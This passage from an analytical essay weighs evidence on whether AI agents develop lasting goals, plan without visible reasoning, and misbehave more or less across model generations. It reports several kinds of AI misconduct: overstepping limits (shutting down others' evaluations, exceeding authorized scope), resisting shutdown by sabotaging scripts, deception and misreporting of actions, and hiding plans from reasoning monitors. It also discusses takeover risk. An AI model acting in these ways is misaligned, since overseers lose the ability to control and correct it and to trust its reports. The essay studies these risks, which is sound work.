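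The agents of 2026 provide partial support for this. They can work for days, and their persistence on seemingly impossible tasks contributed to the incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model introduced in April, Anthropic says the model sometimes takes concerning actions to work around obstacles to finishing a task. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls this reckless but does not use the word to imply anything about the model's reasoning.

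Graham and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest determination to finish a task is different from having a lasting aim. Schlatter and colleagues told models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script so they could keep working, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the resistance largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over finishing the task. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would probably have kept resisting, unless it was hiding that wish.

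The evidence on lasting preferences is mixed too. Mazeika and colleagues gave models thousands of choices between two options and found that larger models' choices were more consistent with a single set of preferences. But Ajayi and colleagues found that models at every level of capability often pick an option and then fail to pick an improved version of it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that pressure from an agent's context can undermine even its assigned goals.

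So far, models seem to be driven mostly by the tasks they are given, rather than by lasting goals of their own. This distinction will matter less as tasks get longer. An agent told to maximize a company's profits for ten years in effect has a ten-year goal, and it would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off throughout that time.

Agents that kept pursuing the same thing across unrelated tasks, or carried on after their users had canceled the work, would be strong evidence against the reader's view. AI that took over nearly all research without ever planning toward goals would be strong evidence against Ruthenis's. If such an AI still dropped any project the moment someone asked, that would also count against a more general form of the pessimists' expectation. Behavior alone may not settle this, though. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness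 in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an AI with bad aims may behave well because it is useful to do so. Extending the reassuring trend past the danger threshold also requires assuming that AI can acquire the abilities it still lacks in the same way it acquired the others, without strong drives of its own.

### Planning without visible reasoning

An AI can keep a plan secret more easily if it does not have to write the plan down. In 2023, Greenblatt estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI could automate research while still having to write out any serious planning. He made this estimate before anyone had measured hidden planning well.

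In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a puzzle in which several equally long paths lead out from a central point. The model had to name the first step on the path to a given endpoint, which it could do reliably only by tracing the whole path. The table shows the longest paths on which models did better than guessing.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
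| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples | 7 |
| Best models trained on five-step puzzles, then tested on longer ones | 8 |
| Models allowed to write out their reasoning | at least 20 |

GPT-4o planned only two steps further ahead than a tiny network. But in earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead when their training included easier puzzles. The low numbers therefore reflect what models learn from success or failure alone. Developers could train a model to plan further ahead, perhaps unintentionally.

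*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that hidden planning improves with model size, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. But its tasks were much simpler, such as writing "an" rather than "a" because the next word will be "accountant", and only Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded. Larger models can get better at planning one word ahead while remaining poor at planning ten steps ahead.

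Greenblatt later made a measurement that is easier to compare with real work, reported on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025). Without writing any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the math problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. (Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times.) The length of problems that models could solve half the time in this way had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, models would not be able to do eight hours' worth of hidden reasoning until about the spring of 2031. The length of software tasks that AI can do with visible reasoning has been doubling every three to four months, so the gap between hidden and visible reasoning has been widening.

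This makes the combination Greenblatt gave 15 percent look more plausible than it did in 2023. But Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at solving problems without written reasoning suggests that the old trend may already be out of date. Greenblatt also found that recent models do better on such problems when given meaningless filler text, from which a reader can learn nothing about their thinking. A schemer also may not need a long plan, because behaving well for now takes hardly any steps and a model could learn it in training as a habit.

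People who rely on reading AI's reasoning would have to reconsider if a model did days of research equally well with its written reasoning turned off. So would people who expect secret plotting, if AI automated research but still failed at ten-minute problems whenever it could not write out its reasoning. Both forecasts also depend on how developers build future models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on how long a chain of computation a model can carry out between readable steps. These limits depend on the model's design, so current measurements would be a poor guide if a new design let AI think at length without words.

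### Misbehavior from one generation to the next

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's cards for 2026 mostly describe improvement. *Overview*, a summary of the card for Mythos Preview, puts the model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8 percent, down from 25 percent two generations earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, notes that the model makes the same overeager mistakes as its predecessors, but reportedly less often than any of them.

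The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, and was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But in Anthropic's tests, the later Mythos 5 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview.

A falling rate is weak evidence for the optimists because some pessimists, like Barak's co-author, also expect the rate to fall as models learn to recognize tests. The Opus 4.8 card mentions "concerning hints" of such awareness. Evidence from outside the companies' own tests is scarcer and more mixed. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models was fairly reassuring, but Redwood Research's criticisms and the summer's incidents with Claude were not.

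The clearest case of a newer model behaving worse comes from OpenAI. The company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception and more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

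*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only that month. Pessimists predict that models will misbehave in these ways as they get better at working alone. If pessimists would have given such a setback a 40 percent chance this year and optimists 20 percent, the cancellation favors the pessimists by a factor of two. But it involves one model from one company, and OpenAI caught the problem before release, as optimists would expect.

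The case also shows that published trends can mislead. If a company releases only the models that pass its tests, its released models can keep getting better behaved even if the models it trains do not. If OpenAI had quietly dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company would have known that the rate had risen. To see the underlying trend, outsiders would need results for every large model a company trains, including the ones it abandons.

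### Fewer failures and a higher cost for each

*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" while also saying that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the analogy Anthropic used to explain this, in which a careful, experienced mountain guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading them up harder mountains.

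The arithmetic is simple:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average cost of a failure.

A fall from 25 to 0.8 percent divides the failure rate by about 31. If people then use the model for ten times as many tasks, and each failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm still roughly triples. The falling rate helps to cause both increases, because people give more access to a system that seldom fails and check its work less often. Greater skill also makes each failure more harmful, since a model that is very good at computer security can get around restrictions that would have stopped a weaker one.

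Optimists can accept all this and argue that the failure rate will fall faster than the harm from each failure rises. If the rate rose at several companies over several model generations, despite serious efforts to reduce it, that would be strong evidence against their view. The pessimists' view would be harder to defend if misbehavior kept falling in ordinary use, where there is no test for models to recognize, while people gave agents more access and more opportunities to gain from misbehaving.

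Extending the falling rate past the danger threshold assumes that models behave well in tests for reasons that would still apply when they could succeed in taking over. Average harm is also of little use as a measure if a single failure could be irreversible. A company can tolerate occasional file deletions because someone can usually restore the files, but an acceptable rate of takeover attempts would have to be extremely low. Testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million, and they would have to run those trials on an AI that believed a takeover could succeed.
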